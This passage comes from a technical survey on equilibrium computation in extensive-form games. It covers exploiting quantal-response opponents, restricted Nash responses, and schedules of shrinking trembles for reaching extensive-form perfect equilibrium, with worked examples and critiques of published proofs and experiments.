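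The logit response breaks the condition because player 1 can benefit from a wrong belief. When player 2 in the entry game takes 1, a player 1 who correctly expects this loses 0.27, while one who wrongly expects player 2 to take 5 rarely enters and loses only 0.007. For the same reason, CFR-QR undervalues "take 1". It evaluates that plan against a player 1 who has already been deterred from entering, not the one who would enter if player 2 took 1.

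Milec and colleagues prove that every response of the logit type, with probabilities proportional to a strictly increasing function of the payoff, fails the condition in some game. A response that depends only on how the actions rank satisfies it. For example, the opponent might play the best action half the time, the second best 30 per cent of the time and the others equally often. Against such an opponent, regret matching in a zero-sum matrix game finds the quantal Stackelberg equilibrium. The two solutions can also coincide by chance, as they did in Leduc hold'em and one-card poker at λ = 1, so Milec and colleagues ran their poker tests at λ = 2.

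### The cost of optimising the commitment directly

One can also maximise the payoff against QR(x) by gradient ascent, including the effect of x on the opponent's response in the gradient. The payoff can have several peaks, however. In a two-by-four matrix game from Milec and colleagues with λ = 0.92, the rational player does best by playing the first row either 12 or 88 per cent of the time, but gradient ascent can get stuck at the quantal Nash equilibrium, a slightly lower peak at 50 per cent.

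Finding the leader's best commitment against a quantal follower in a game tree is NP-hard, even if the game is zero-sum. The proof turns a list of numbers into a game in which the leader sorts the numbers into two groups and the follower picks one. The leader's payoff is the total of the chosen group. The follower prefers the smaller total, so the leader earns the most when the totals are equal and the follower picks at random. Finding the best commitment would therefore settle whether the list can be split into two groups with equal totals, which is a classic NP-hard problem.

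Gradient ascent from a Nash equilibrium had the highest gain of the methods Milec and colleagues tested on small random games. It became too slow in games of moderate size, while the running times of the regret methods grew much more slowly. They left out random games in which gradient ascent returned the Nash strategy. For the smallest kind of game, they had to generate 3,571 to keep 300, so modelling the opponent usually gained nothing there. For the largest kind, they had to generate only 317 to keep the same number.

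### Restricted Nash response

The gains described so far depend on the model of the opponent being right. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, limit the damage from a wrong model. They assume the opponent follows a fixed strategy, for example one built from observed hands, with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible. The other player's equilibrium strategy under this assumption is called a restricted Nash response. It is a Nash strategy at p = 0 and a best response to the model at p = 1.

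*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the corresponding game as two copies of the original joined by a chance move that only the opponent sees. In one copy, chance makes the opponent's decisions according to the model, and in the other the opponent chooses freely. This is an ordinary zero-sum game, so CFR can solve it. The rational player's counterfactual values are a weighted sum, with weight p on the values against the model and 1 − p on the values against the free opponent.

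Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response. If a restricted Nash response has exploitability ε, the free opponent holds it to exactly ε below the value of the game. Any other strategy with exploitability of at most ε earns at least as much against the free opponent. If it also earned more against the model, it would earn more in the combined game, and the restricted Nash response would not be a best response there.

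Matching pennies shows the effect of p. Suppose the model plays heads 60 per cent of the time, and the rational player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. Always playing heads earns 0.2 against the model and −1 against a free opponent, so it beats playing 50–50 only if 0.2p > 1 − p, that is, p > 5/6. Below that threshold, the restricted Nash response is 50–50 and makes no use of the model. A large game has many such switching points, so its trade-off curve is much smoother.

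Johanson and colleagues tested the method on limit Texas hold'em, using a simplified version with 6.45 billion states. For each of seven poker programs, they chose p so that the response's exploitability in the simplified game was about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. The table gives the winnings in the full game, in the same unit.

| Opponent | Equilibrium strategy | Best response to the model | Restricted Nash response |
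|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 111 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 31 |

Against the two weakest programs, the limit on exploitability cost most of the possible winnings. Against the three S programs it cost almost nothing.

The benefit of the restricted Nash response appears when the opponent is not the expected one. The best response to A60 lost an average of 472 against the other seven programs in the tournament, which included the equilibrium strategy. The restricted Nash response to A60 won an average of 7 against them, much less than the equilibrium strategy's 51.

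A single p works poorly when there are few observations, because it applies the same confidence to every part of the model. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that with fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the response both more exploitable and less profitable against the real opponent. They instead set p separately at each information set. In one version, p rises in proportion to the number of observations there and reaches its maximum after ten. With this change, using as few as 100 observed games did little harm. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* uses the same kind of mixture at each information set.

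### Restricted quantal response

Milec and colleagues apply the idea to an opponent who adapts. In each iteration of their restricted quantal response, the opponent plays the quantal response with probability p and a best response otherwise. The program starts p at 0.5, moves it in whichever direction seems to raise the gain, and after a few thousand iterations fixes p and restarts the computation with that value. The optimality proof for the restricted Nash response does not carry over, because the opponent's quantal response changes with the rational player's strategy.

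A simpler alternative, COMB, mixes a Nash strategy with a quantal Nash strategy in sequence form and tries 11 weights. In the entry game, "take 1" is a Nash strategy for player 2 and earns 0.269 against the quantal entrant. Mixing in "take 5" with weight 0.1 raises this to 0.277, almost the best possible. But the result depends on which Nash strategy CFR returns. If it returns the 50–50 plan, mixing in "take 5" never improves on the 0.142 that this plan earns alone.

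Restricted quantal response would not help in either of the small games above. X is better than Y against every column player, and taking 5 is better than taking 1 whenever player 1 sometimes enters, so restricted quantal response returns the quantal Nash strategy for any positive p. It can help in games where the rational player has to mix, because the best responder moves the mix back towards equilibrium.

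The largest test was Goofspiel with seven cards, a game with almost 100 million histories. It was too large for gradient ascent, and COMB needed too much memory. Each of the other methods ran for 1,000 iterations:

| Method | Gain against the quantal opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | 1.191 | 0.115 |
| CFR-QR | 2.357 | 4.045 |
| Restricted quantal response | 2.412 | 3.849 |

Restricted quantal response had a slightly higher gain and slightly lower exploitability than CFR-QR. The reduction in exploitability was larger in the smaller random games. Here, restricted quantal response had twice the gain of CFR but about 33 times the exploitability. If the opponent is either the modelled quantal player or a perfect one, then by these numbers restricted quantal response is better than CFR only when the quantal player is more than 75 per cent likely.

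That comparison may be too harsh, since few real opponents find the perfect reply. Davis, Burch and Bowling cite an experiment with a pool of Leduc strategies in which the correlation between exploitability and rank by total winnings was only 0.15. Milec and colleagues also tried training CFR-QR against an opponent with a higher λ than the real one. Doubling λ worked best, and the resulting strategy beat the quantal Nash strategy, but on average it did not beat restricted quantal response.

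### A penalty on distance from equilibrium

Farina and colleagues, in their 2018 paper, replace the worst-case opponent with a penalty for straying from a Nash strategy x° computed in advance. In round t the exploiter observes the opponent's strategy yₜ and incurs the loss

−xᵀAyₜ + αD(x, x°)

where D is a squared distance summed over information sets, each weighted by the player's own probability of reaching it. This is the form of loss that their decomposition theorem allows, so the exploiter can minimise regret locally, with gradient descent at each information set.

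They tested this against a fixed opponent, the strategy CFR+ had produced when its gap reached 0.1. Training stopped after 5,000 iterations or when the average regret fell to 0.0005. As α decreased, the exploiter won more but became more exploitable itself. The paper plots this trade-off but gives no numbers for it in the text.

In matching pennies against the 60 per cent opponent, the penalty produces the intermediate strategies that restricted Nash response skips. With D equal to half the squared distance and α = 4, the exploiter plays heads 55 per cent of the time, gaining 0.02 with an exploitability of 0.1. With α = 1, it plays heads 70 per cent of the time, gaining 0.08 with an exploitability of 0.4. Changing α only requires re-solving a one-player problem, whereas each new p in a restricted Nash response requires solving for a new equilibrium.

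The drawback is that a strategy can be far from one equilibrium without being exploitable. Suppose player 1 in the entry game enters a fifth of the time and player 2's precomputed strategy is the 50–50 plan from plain CFR. With α = 2, player 2 takes 5 with probability 0.7 and gains 0.76 per game. Always taking 5 would gain 1 and is just as safe, since none of player 2's plans is exploitable in this game. A restricted Nash response takes 5 every time for any p above zero.

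## Shrinking the trembles to reach a perfect equilibrium

With a fixed tremble ε, a solver reaches only an equilibrium of the perturbed game. To approach an extensive-form perfect equilibrium (EFPE), it has to work through a series of such games with ever smaller trembles. This requires an inner solver for each tremble size and an outer schedule that sets when the tremble shrinks and by how much.

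Starting with large trembles also saves time, because small trembles slow the correction of early errors at rarely reached positions. An algorithm can correct its strategy while the trembles are large and keep the corrections as the trembles shrink. It can also solve each intermediate game roughly, since these games are only steps toward the limit.

### Averages and multiple equilibria

CFR's guarantees concern the average strategy, which includes strategies computed with every tremble size used so far. Suppose a solver for the entry game starts with a tremble of 0.1, halves it nine times, and spends equally long on each of the ten values. Even if it plays every perturbed equilibrium exactly, the plain average has an exploitability of 0.1, while the last strategy has 0.001. Weighting iteration t by t, as CFR+ does, lowers the average's exploitability only to 0.03. The program could restart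 the average whenever the tremble shrinks, but each new average would then need further iterations to dilute its own poor early strategies. An inner solver whose last iterate converges avoids this and doesn't need memory to store an average.

The last iterate needs an equilibrium to converge to, but perturbed games often have many. Suppose player 2 in the entry game can take 5 either in cash or by cheque. Every mix of the two is then equally good at every tremble size, so the solver may end each phase at a different mix. This is harmless here, but Bernasconi and colleagues point out that the equilibria of perturbed games can also jump or branch as ε changes, and that last-iterate methods depend on a unique equilibrium.

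### A unique target for each tremble size

Bernasconi and colleagues get a unique target by adding an entropy penalty that has the tremble built in. For each pair of λ and ε they solve

max over x, min over y, of xᵀAy − (1/λ)ψ(x) + (1/λ)ψ(y)

ψ(x) = Σ over I of α(I) × π(x, I) × Σ over a of (x(I, a) − ε) log(x(I, a) − ε)

This is the dilated entropy of the plan-form quantal equilibrium, except that each information set has a positive weight α(I) and every action's probability is shifted by ε. The shift makes the slope of ψ infinite where an action's probability falls to ε, so every action stays above this minimum without a separate constraint.

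The penalty is strongly convex, so the equilibrium is unique, and it changes smoothly with λ and ε. At a single decision with weight 1, n actions and action values v, the best reply is

x(a) = ε + (1 − nε) × exp(λv(a)) / Σ over b of exp(λv(b))

Every action gets the minimum probability, and the logit rule distributes the rest. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that the equilibrium of this game is also an approximate equilibrium of the perturbed game without the penalty, with an error of order 1/λ.

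A schedule with ε going to zero and λ going to infinity does not always lead to an EFPE, because an error of order 1/λ in the whole game can allow a large mistake at a rarely reached information set. If play reaches that set with probability ε, a player can lose as much as 1/(λε) there while losing only 1/λ in the whole game. The error therefore has to shrink faster than the probability of reaching the set.

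### The order of the limits

In the entry game, with all entropy weights set to 1, the probability p that player 1 enters and the probability q that player 2 takes 5 satisfy

p = ε + (1 − 2ε) / (1 + exp(λ(1 + 4q)))

q = ε + (1 − 2ε) / (1 + exp(−4λp))

When λ is large, player 1 enters almost only by trembling, so p is very close to ε and player 2's plan depends on the product λε. The table compares three schedules.

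| Tremble ε | Exploitability | q with λ = 1/√ε | q with λ = 1/ε | q with λ = 1/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.597 | 0.972 | 0.990 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.532 | 0.981 | 0.999 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.510 | 0.982 | 0.9999 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.982 | 1 |

Only the last schedule reaches the EFPE, "stay out, take 5". With λ = 1/√ε, the entropy term outweighs the shrinking payoffs, and player 2 ends at the 50–50 plan, which is also the limit of the plan-form quantal equilibrium. With λ = 1/ε, the two effects balance, and player 2 keeps choosing 1 almost 2 per cent of the time. Exploitability is the same in all three columns, so it cannot be used on its own to identify the schedule that reaches the EFPE.

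Bernasconi and colleagues show the same effect in a game where both players move once and simultaneously. The payoffs are those of the row player:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Y is better than Z in every column, so the row player never chooses Z in equilibrium. Columns A and C give the same payoffs against X and Y. The column player must choose B two thirds of the time but can divide the remaining third between A and C in any way. If the row player plays Z by mistake, the column player loses 0.2 with C and 0.6 with A, so in the only EFPE the column player puts the whole third on C. If ε goes to zero first and λ to infinity afterwards, the third is split equally between A and C because of the entropy penalty. If λ goes to infinity first, the solution is the EFPE.

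Their main result on schedules is that every game has a function μ such that any schedule with 1/λ < μ(ε) leads to an EFPE. The proof approximates the safe order of limits. For each fixed ε, the regularised equilibria approach an equilibrium of the perturbed game as λ grows, and these perturbed-game equilibria approach an EFPE as ε shrinks. If λ is large enough at each ε, the distance from the regularised equilibrium to the perturbed one and the distance from there to the EFPE both vanish as ε shrinks.

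The theorem does not specify μ, which depends on the game. In the entry game, μ(ε) = ε² is small enough. Suppose instead that player 1 must pass through k gates before player 2 gets to choose, and that each gate lowers player 1's payoff by 1. Player 1 then gets through only by slipping k times, so player 2's plan depends on λεᵏ instead of λε. If λ = 1/ε², then as ε goes to 0, player 2 learns to take 5 behind one gate, but takes it 98.2 per cent of the time behind two and only half the time behind three. For player 2 to learn to take 5 behind three gates, λ must grow faster than 1/ε³.

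A player's own later trembles also matter. In Ganzfried's stop-or-continue tree, continuing is worse than stopping only by the probability that the player trembles later, which is about ε. With unit weights, as ε goes to 0, the probability of stopping tends to one half if λ = 1/√ε, to 73 per cent if λ = 1/ε, and to 1, its value in the EFPE, if λ = 1/ε².

The exact numbers depend on the entropy weights. Bernasconi and colleagues set α(I) to 2 at a player's last decisions and to larger values further up the tree, because their proof of strong convexity requires it. In the entry game, a weight of 2 halves the effective λ, so with λ = 1/ε player 2 would take 5 only 88 per cent of the time. The schedule λ = 1/ε² still leads to the EFPE.

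### Phases and local updates

The algorithm of Bernasconi and colleagues was the first iterative method proven to converge to an exact EFPE. It works in phases. Phase k sets a tremble ε and a precision λ from the schedule, starts from the previous phase's final strategies, and runs the inner solver for βᵏ iterations, where β is slightly above 1. The algorithm outputs the last strategy.

The inner solver is optimistic mirror descent, in which each player keeps a base strategy and plays a forecast. One iteration has three steps:

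1. Both players play their forecasts and observe the value of each action.
2. Each player updates the base strategy with these values.
3. Each player applies the same update once more to the new base strategy, on the guess that the next values will resemble the last ones. The result is the next forecast.

The update at a single decision with weight 1 has a closed form. With step size η and current strategy x,

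s(a) = (x(a) − ε)^(λ/(λ + η)) × exp(ηλv(a)/(λ + η))

new x(a) = ε + (1 − nε) × s(a) / Σ over b of s(b)

The exponent λ/(λ + η) is slightly below 1, so it pulls the freely distributed part of the strategy towards uniform play, while the exponential gives more weight to better actions. Without the tremble and the forecast, the rule is the magnetic mirror descent update of Sokota and colleagues with a uniform magnet. In a game tree, one sweep from the leaves to the root applies the rule at every information set and passes the resulting values up, as in CFR.

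Bernasconi and colleagues keep the entropy penalty exact inside each update. Ordinary mirror descent would replace the penalty with its slope at the current strategy, which fails here because the slope is infinite at the boundary. The exact update takes little compute because it has a closed form.

For fixed λ and ε, the inner solver's last iterate approaches the regularised equilibrium at a linear rate. After t iterations, its distance from that equilibrium is at most a constant times (λ/(λ + η))^(t/2). This bound holds if η is at most 1/(√2‖A‖), where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the payoff matrix can stretch a vector. In the entry game ‖A‖ is √26, so η can be at most 0.139.

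Higher precision slows this rate. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 1/ε² = 10,000, the bound takes about 660,000 iterations to fall by a factor of 100. With ε = 0.001, it takes about 66 million. Actual progress in the entry game is much faster. Once player 1 enters only by mistake, the odds that player 2 takes 5 grow by about 0.55 per cent per iteration, so player 2 goes from taking 5 half the time to taking it 98 per cent of the time in fewer than a thousand iterations. With ε = 0.001 this takes about ten times as long, and every further slip on the path multiplies the time by 1/ε. A better inner solver cannot remove this factor as long as it learns from counterfactual values, but the earlier phases reduce it by supplying a good starting plan.

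### What the guarantees cover

The convergence theorem requires λ² to be at most ηβᵏ/2 in phase k, so λ can grow no faster than the square root of the total number of iterations T. Under this condition and the one on 1/λ, the last strategy of each phase converges to an EFPE.

Bernasconi and colleagues also bound the exploitability by a constant times 1/λ, which becomes a constant times 1/√T when λ grows as fast as allowed. The bound covers only gains from deviations that play every action with probability at least ε, because the proof evaluates the shifted entropy, which is undefined for other strategies. In the original game, the forced trembles add a term of order ε to the exploitability.

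Dividing the entry game's payoffs by 5 puts them between −1 and 1, as the theorem assumes. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 10,000, the stated bound for the exact regularised equilibrium is 0.0022, but the exploitability is 0.01 because player 1 enters 1 per cent of the time. Exploitability also ends up above the stated bound on any schedule that reaches this game's EFPE, because λε must then go to infinity and ε eventually exceeds any multiple of 1/λ. With λ = 1/ε² and the fastest growth of λ that the theorem allows, exploitability in the original game falls as T^(−1/4).

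Shorter phases would recover most of the loss. The theorem requires 2λ²/η iterations per phase, but at the linear rate the error falls to order 1/λ after about (2λ/η) log λ iterations, up to a factor that depends on the starting point. For λ = 10,000 in the entry game, that is 1.3 million iterations instead of 1.4 billion. With phases of this length, exploitability in the entry game would fall at a rate close to 1/√T.

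No rate is known for the distance to the EFPE. For Nash equilibria, a bound on exploitability gives a bound on distance, because exploitability grows at least in proportion to the distance from the nearest Nash equilibrium. This does not work for an EFPE, since "stay out, take 1" has zero exploitability but is far from "stay out, take 5". In the perturbed game, exploitability does grow at least in proportion to distance, but by a factor that shrinks with the tremble. Moving player 2's plan away from equilibrium by s adds only 4εs to exploitability. Bernasconi and colleagues note that, even for single-move games without trembles, a rate would require knowing how fast quantal equilibria approach their limit, which is an open problem.

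### Experiments with shrinking trembles

Bernasconi and colleagues ran their algorithm for ten million iterations on Kuhn poker, two sizes of Leduc poker, Goofspiel with three cards, the matrix game above and a game called deep rock-paper-scissors. In deep rock-paper-scissors, every Nash equilibrium has player 1 end the game at once, so all later plans are arbitrary. They compared their algorithm with plain CFR and the excessive gap technique, each run without trembles and with fixed trembles of 0.01 and 0.001. CFR returned its average strategy, and the other algorithms returned their last strategy.

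The new algorithm had the lowest average information-set regret in every game. It also had the lowest exploitability in Kuhn poker and in both versions of Leduc, by two orders of magnitude in the larger one. In the matrix game, it ended more than ten times closer to the EFPE than the other methods.

In deep rock-paper-scissors, plain CFR was two orders of magnitude less exploitable than every other method. Bernasconi and colleagues leave this unexplained. A likely cause is that plain CFR can stop playing the losing opening moves, while an algorithm with trembles has to keep playing them with probability ε.

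These results have three weaknesses. The tests did not include CFR+. The paper reports the average information-set regret but not the largest. The schedule cannot be run as printed, with the tremble in phase k set to (1 − 10⁻⁴)ᵏ and β set to 1.001. The first phases would require a probability of almost 1 for every action. Ten million iterations would cover only about 9,200 phases, after which the tremble would still be 0.4. The runs must have used a different scaling, so anyone reproducing them has to find their own schedule.

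The printed rule λ = 1/ε² can also fail to meet the conditions of the paper's theorem in a deep game, as the three-gate example shows. A user can test for this by checking the plans at points reached only after several opponent slips. If these plans drift back towards uniform play as the tremble shrinks, λ is growing too slowly.

### Other inner solvers for a fixed tremble

Any method that solves perturbed games could replace mirror descent inside the outer schedule. *The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2022) introduces Reg-CFR, which keeps the structure of CFR but adds a penalty to the payoffs and runs an optimistic form of mirror descent at each information set. The algorithm sets the step size at each information set according to how much the action values there have changed so far. The step size stops shrinking when the values settle,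 so it needs no tuning.

With a fixed tremble and a squared-distance penalty of small enough weight τ, the average strategy converges at a rate of 1/T, compared with 1/√T for CFR+ with trembles. When τ = 0, it converges at the same rate to the equilibrium of the perturbed game. When τ is positive, the last iterate also converges, but no rate is known. The proof shows that the distances between the iterates and the regularised equilibrium sum to at most C/τ over all iterations, where C depends on the tremble, so the distances must go to zero.

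Without trembles, C can grow as fast as T^(1/4), and the guarantees weaken. The average converges at a rate of T^(−3/4), and among the individual iterates only the best has a guarantee, which bounds its exploitability in the original game at order T^(−1/4). Trembles therefore change the solution and also make the problem easier for this algorithm.

Liu and colleagues also shrink the penalty, halving τ whenever the gap of the regularised game has fallen to a quarter of its value at the previous halving. They keep the tremble fixed and use this rule to approach a Nash equilibrium, so the rule would need an extra condition to lead to an EFPE. The table of schedules for the entry game shows that the penalty must vanish faster than the tremble, whatever triggers the changes.

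Regret matching usually beats mirror descent in practice, but it long had no last-iterate guarantee in games of this kind. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Solving Extensive-Form Games* that plain CFR+ converges in its last iterate on perturbed games with a penalty. Trembles help the proof because an equilibrium of a perturbed game is a best response at every information set, including those that would never be reached without trembles.

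A solver for a series of games also has to start each game with the regret totals of the last one. If the totals start at zero, the step size of regret matching+ has no effect, because it scales all totals equally. If they start elsewhere, the step size matters relative to the inherited totals. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Solving Games*, a preprint by Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), shows that every combination of starting totals and step size produces the same strategies as another combination that its main theorem covers. Convergence therefore holds for any starting totals and any step size. According to the preprint, the method would fail to converge on the original game without this property.

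The resulting algorithm, RTCFR+, beat earlier methods with last-iterate guarantees on nine versions of Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Goofspiel, Liar's Dice and Battleship. According to Meng and colleagues, it also did no worse than CFR algorithms that return average strategies, which no earlier last-iterate method had achieved. However, RTCFR+ is designed to find a Nash equilibrium, and its trembles are there for the proof. An EFPE solver could use the inner result but would need its own outer schedule.

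| Inner solver | Solution at a fixed tremble | Proved convergence |
|---|---|---|
| CFR+ with trembles | Equilibrium of the perturbed game | Average, at rate 1/√T |
| Mirror descent of Bernasconi and colleagues | Perturbed game with shifted entropy | Last iterate, at a linear rate |
| Reg-CFR without a penalty | Equilibrium of the perturbed game | Average, at rate 1/T |
| Reg-CFR with a squared penalty | Perturbed game with the penalty | Average, at rate 1/T, and last iterate without a rate |
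| CFR+ as analysed by Meng and colleagues | Perturbed game with a penalty | Last iterate, for any step size and starting totals |

All of these guarantees assume that the program sweeps the whole tree in every iteration. Masaka and colleagues, who sample single plays instead, impose no minimum probabilities, but one of their anchor penalties acts somewhat like a tremble. For an action with probability π(a) and anchor probability σ(a), it adds a multiple of

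(σ(a) − π(a)) / π(a)

to the payoff. This bonus grows without limit as π(a) approaches zero, so no action disappears. Weighted by the action probabilities, the bonuses at an information set add up to exactly zero. Bonuses from later decisions therefore cancel on the way up the tree and add no sampling noise there.

Their review of earlier work also reports that optimistic methods, which rely on the next payoffs resembling the last ones, become unstable when the payoffs are noisy estimates. This is a concern for EFPE solvers because the inner solver of Bernasconi and colleagues and Reg-CFR are both optimistic. Small trembles make sampling harder still, because a position reached only after three trembles has a weight of ε³ in the values, and estimating so small a number takes many samples. No published experiment has tested a shrinking-tremble method with sampling.

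*Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) and *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) concern linear last-iterate rates for the kind of method Zhang and colleagues developed. To speed up the search for an EFPE, such a rate would have to hold in perturbed game trees without becoming arbitrarily slow as the trembles shrink.

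### Reward transformation

Ren and colleagues built on an early version of the method by Meng and colleagues and added trembles that shrink during the run. Their inner solver is CFR with regret matching+, the tremble update from 2017 and one extra term, called reward transformation. At each information set, the value of action a becomes

v(a) + μ(r(a) − x(a))

where x is the current strategy, r is a reference strategy and μ is a small weight. The term rewards actions that x plays less often than r and so pulls x towards r. The program runs T iterations with a fixed reference, makes the latest strategy the new reference, and continues with the same regret totals. One printed formula in the paper has the opposite signs and would reward distance from the reference, but the update rule is consistent with a pull towards it.

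The moving reference solves a problem that a fixed entropy penalty has. In the entry game with a tremble of 0.001, an entropy weight of 0.01 (λ = 100) holds player 2 at taking 5 only 60 per cent of the time, however long the solver runs. With reward transformation and μ = 0.01, the exact solution for a reference that takes 5 with probability r is

q = r + 2ε/μ = r + 0.2

up to the maximum of 0.999. Starting from a 50–50 reference, player 2 takes 5 with probability 0.7 after the first block of iterations, 0.9 after the second and 0.999 after the third. The penalty vanishes as the reference approaches the equilibrium, so μ can stay fixed. A smaller tremble costs more blocks instead of producing a wrong answer. With ε = 0.00001, each block moves the plan by only 0.002, and player 2 needs 250 blocks.

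### Letting regret decide when to shrink

At the start of each block, Ren and colleagues' program computes the largest information-set regret of the current strategies. If this regret is below a threshold δ, the program multiplies both the tremble ε and δ by a decay factor between 0 and 1. Otherwise it keeps the tremble and runs another block. The tremble therefore shrinks only when regret is below δ at every information set, including those the opponent rarely allows the player to reach.

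The threshold δ has to allow for regret that the trembles cause. In the exact equilibrium of the perturbed entry game, player 1 still enters with probability ε and could gain 5ε − 4ε² by always staying out. With ε = 0.1 this gain is 0.46, so a threshold of 0.5 works, but a threshold of 0.4 would keep the tremble at 0.1 forever. Because ε and δ shrink by the same factor, a ratio δ/ε that starts too low stays too low. The right ratio depends on the payoffs. Ren and colleagues describe a zero largest regret as the sign of an exact perturbed equilibrium, which can only be true if the regret counts only deviations that obey the trembles.

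They chose the parameters for each game by grid search:

| Game | Iterations per block | μ | First ε | First δ | Decay factor | Reductions to reach ε ≤ 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 5 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Leduc 3 | 200 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Leduc 5 | 200 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Goofspiel, 3 cards | 20 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 90 |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 30 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 44 |
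| Liar's Dice, 5 sides | 1 | none | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Liar's Dice, 6 sides | 1 | none | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 |

The settings differ widely even between similar games. Leduc 3 needs a single cut by a factor of ten, while three-card Goofspiel needs 90 cuts of 5 per cent. The values for Leduc 3 also lie outside the paper's grid, so they must have been adjusted further. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) reports that reward transformation is very sensitive to such hand-tuned parameters, and that poor choices make the algorithm converge slowly, oscillate or stall.

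### Results on the seven games

Ren and colleagues compared their adaptive method with CFR+, the excessive gap technique and a regularised form of optimistic mirror descent. They ran these three methods without trembles, with trembles, and with the shrinking schedule of Bernasconi and colleagues. They plotted results against the number of passes through the game tree, because CFR+ and the excessive gap technique need more passes per iteration. The adaptive method did best on both exploitability and the largest information-set regret, and its exploitability fell at a rate close to 1/T. The tremble ended at or below 0.001 in every game.

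The algorithm did best on Liar's Dice, but this result is the least informative about reward transformation. With one iteration per block, the reference always equals the current strategy, so the extra term is zero and the algorithm reduces to CFR+ with shrinking trembles. It reached an equilibrium within about 20 iterations, and the largest information-set regret fell below 10⁻¹⁰. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the game having a strict equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the only best response to the other's. The last iterate of CFR+ is known to converge in games with a strict equilibrium.

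In the other games the largest information-set regret went up and down during the run, most visibly in Leduc 5. Each time the tremble shrinks, the equilibrium of the perturbed game moves and the solver has to converge again. There is also no averaging to smooth the last iterate. A program that stops at an arbitrary moment may return a bad strategy, so it makes sense to save the strategy whenever the regret test succeeds and return the latest saved one.

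The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because the rivals with fixed trembles used only 0.001, which is below the range that had worked best in the 2017 experiments, and the adaptive method had its parameters tuned separately for each game. The experiments still show that one run can combine the fast repair that large trembles give with the low exploitability that small ones give. They do not show how much the method would gain over a well-chosen fixed tremble in a game that nobody has tuned for.

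### Gaps in the convergence proof

For a fixed tremble, Ren and colleagues state that some iterate within each block comes within order 1/√T of the block's solution. They also state that the strategies converge over many blocks to the equilibrium of the perturbed game, provided that each block runs for infinitely many iterations. The blocks in the experiments ran for 1 to 200 iterations, and the paper relies on tuning to make this enough.

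The step from single-move games to game trees has a more serious gap. The proof applies the single-move result separately at every information set, but in a tree, the action values at one information set depend on the strategies at all the others, which change at the same time. Liu and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle to last-iterate results for CFR. The single-move result also guarantees only that some iteration is good, and this could be a different iteration at each information set, whereas the proof for trees needs one iteration that is good at all of them. The theorem by Meng and colleagues is the better foundation for an inner solver of this kind.

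No theorem covers the process of shrinking the trembles. Ren and colleagues argue that each cut in the tremble leaves a perturbed game that their solver can handle, so the limit should be an EFPE. This assumes that the regret falls below the threshold again after every cut, and the entry game shows that this depends on the ratio of δ to ε. The argument also does not settle where the strategies go if the perturbed games have many equilibria. The reference strategy keeps each block close to the last one but, unlike the entropy used by Bernasconi and colleagues, does not select a single branch.

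## Other refinements and exact methods

The iterative methods approach an extensive-form perfect equilibrium (EFPE) at an unknown rate and need a schedule that suits the game. If a game is small enough for a linear program, exact methods can compute the equilibrium itself. But EFPE isn't always the right target, because it has players guard against their own future mistakes.

### Whose mistakes count

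Suppose player 1 can stop for a payoff of 1 or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2 either ends the game, giving player 1 a payoff of 1.5, or lets player 1 choose between 1 and 0. Continuing and then choosing 1 yields 1 if player 2 plays well and 1.5 if player 2 makes a mistake, while stopping always yields 1.

If every action has the same minimum probability ε, player 1 sometimes takes 0 by mistake after continuing. This loses player 1 about ε, while the opponent's mistakes add only 0.5ε, so player 1 stops. Stopping is the only EFPE, although another plan is never worse and sometimes better. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, present quasi-perfect equilibrium as the solution to this problem. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, which Eric van Damme introduced in 1984, players allow for their opponent's mistakes but assume they will make none themselves later,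 so player 1 continues.

Quasi-perfect equilibrium suits programs better than EFPE, whose prescribed moves also depend on the relative sizes of the trembles. If player 2 trembled more than about twice as often as player 1, continuing would be correct even under EFPE.

Farina and Sandholm (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, propose one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium for programs that play against people. In this equilibrium, only the opponent trembles. A program that plays as player 2 in the entry game takes 5, because the opponent may enter by mistake. They prove that every two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall has such an equilibrium, and that it is always a Nash equilibrium. They warn against using it in other games, where it can let a player rely on empty threats. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) instead limits the mistakes to publicly observable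 ones.

Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) differs from these concepts by requiring larger mistakes to be less likely than smaller ones. It gives a worse action at most ε times the probability of a better one, then lets ε go to zero. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with a game by Peter Bro Miltersen and Troels Bjerre Sørensen. Player 1 secretly picks heads or tails and may also give player 2 a gift of 1, which is always a mistake. Player 2 sees whether there is a gift, then guesses heads or tails and wins 1 if the guess is right.

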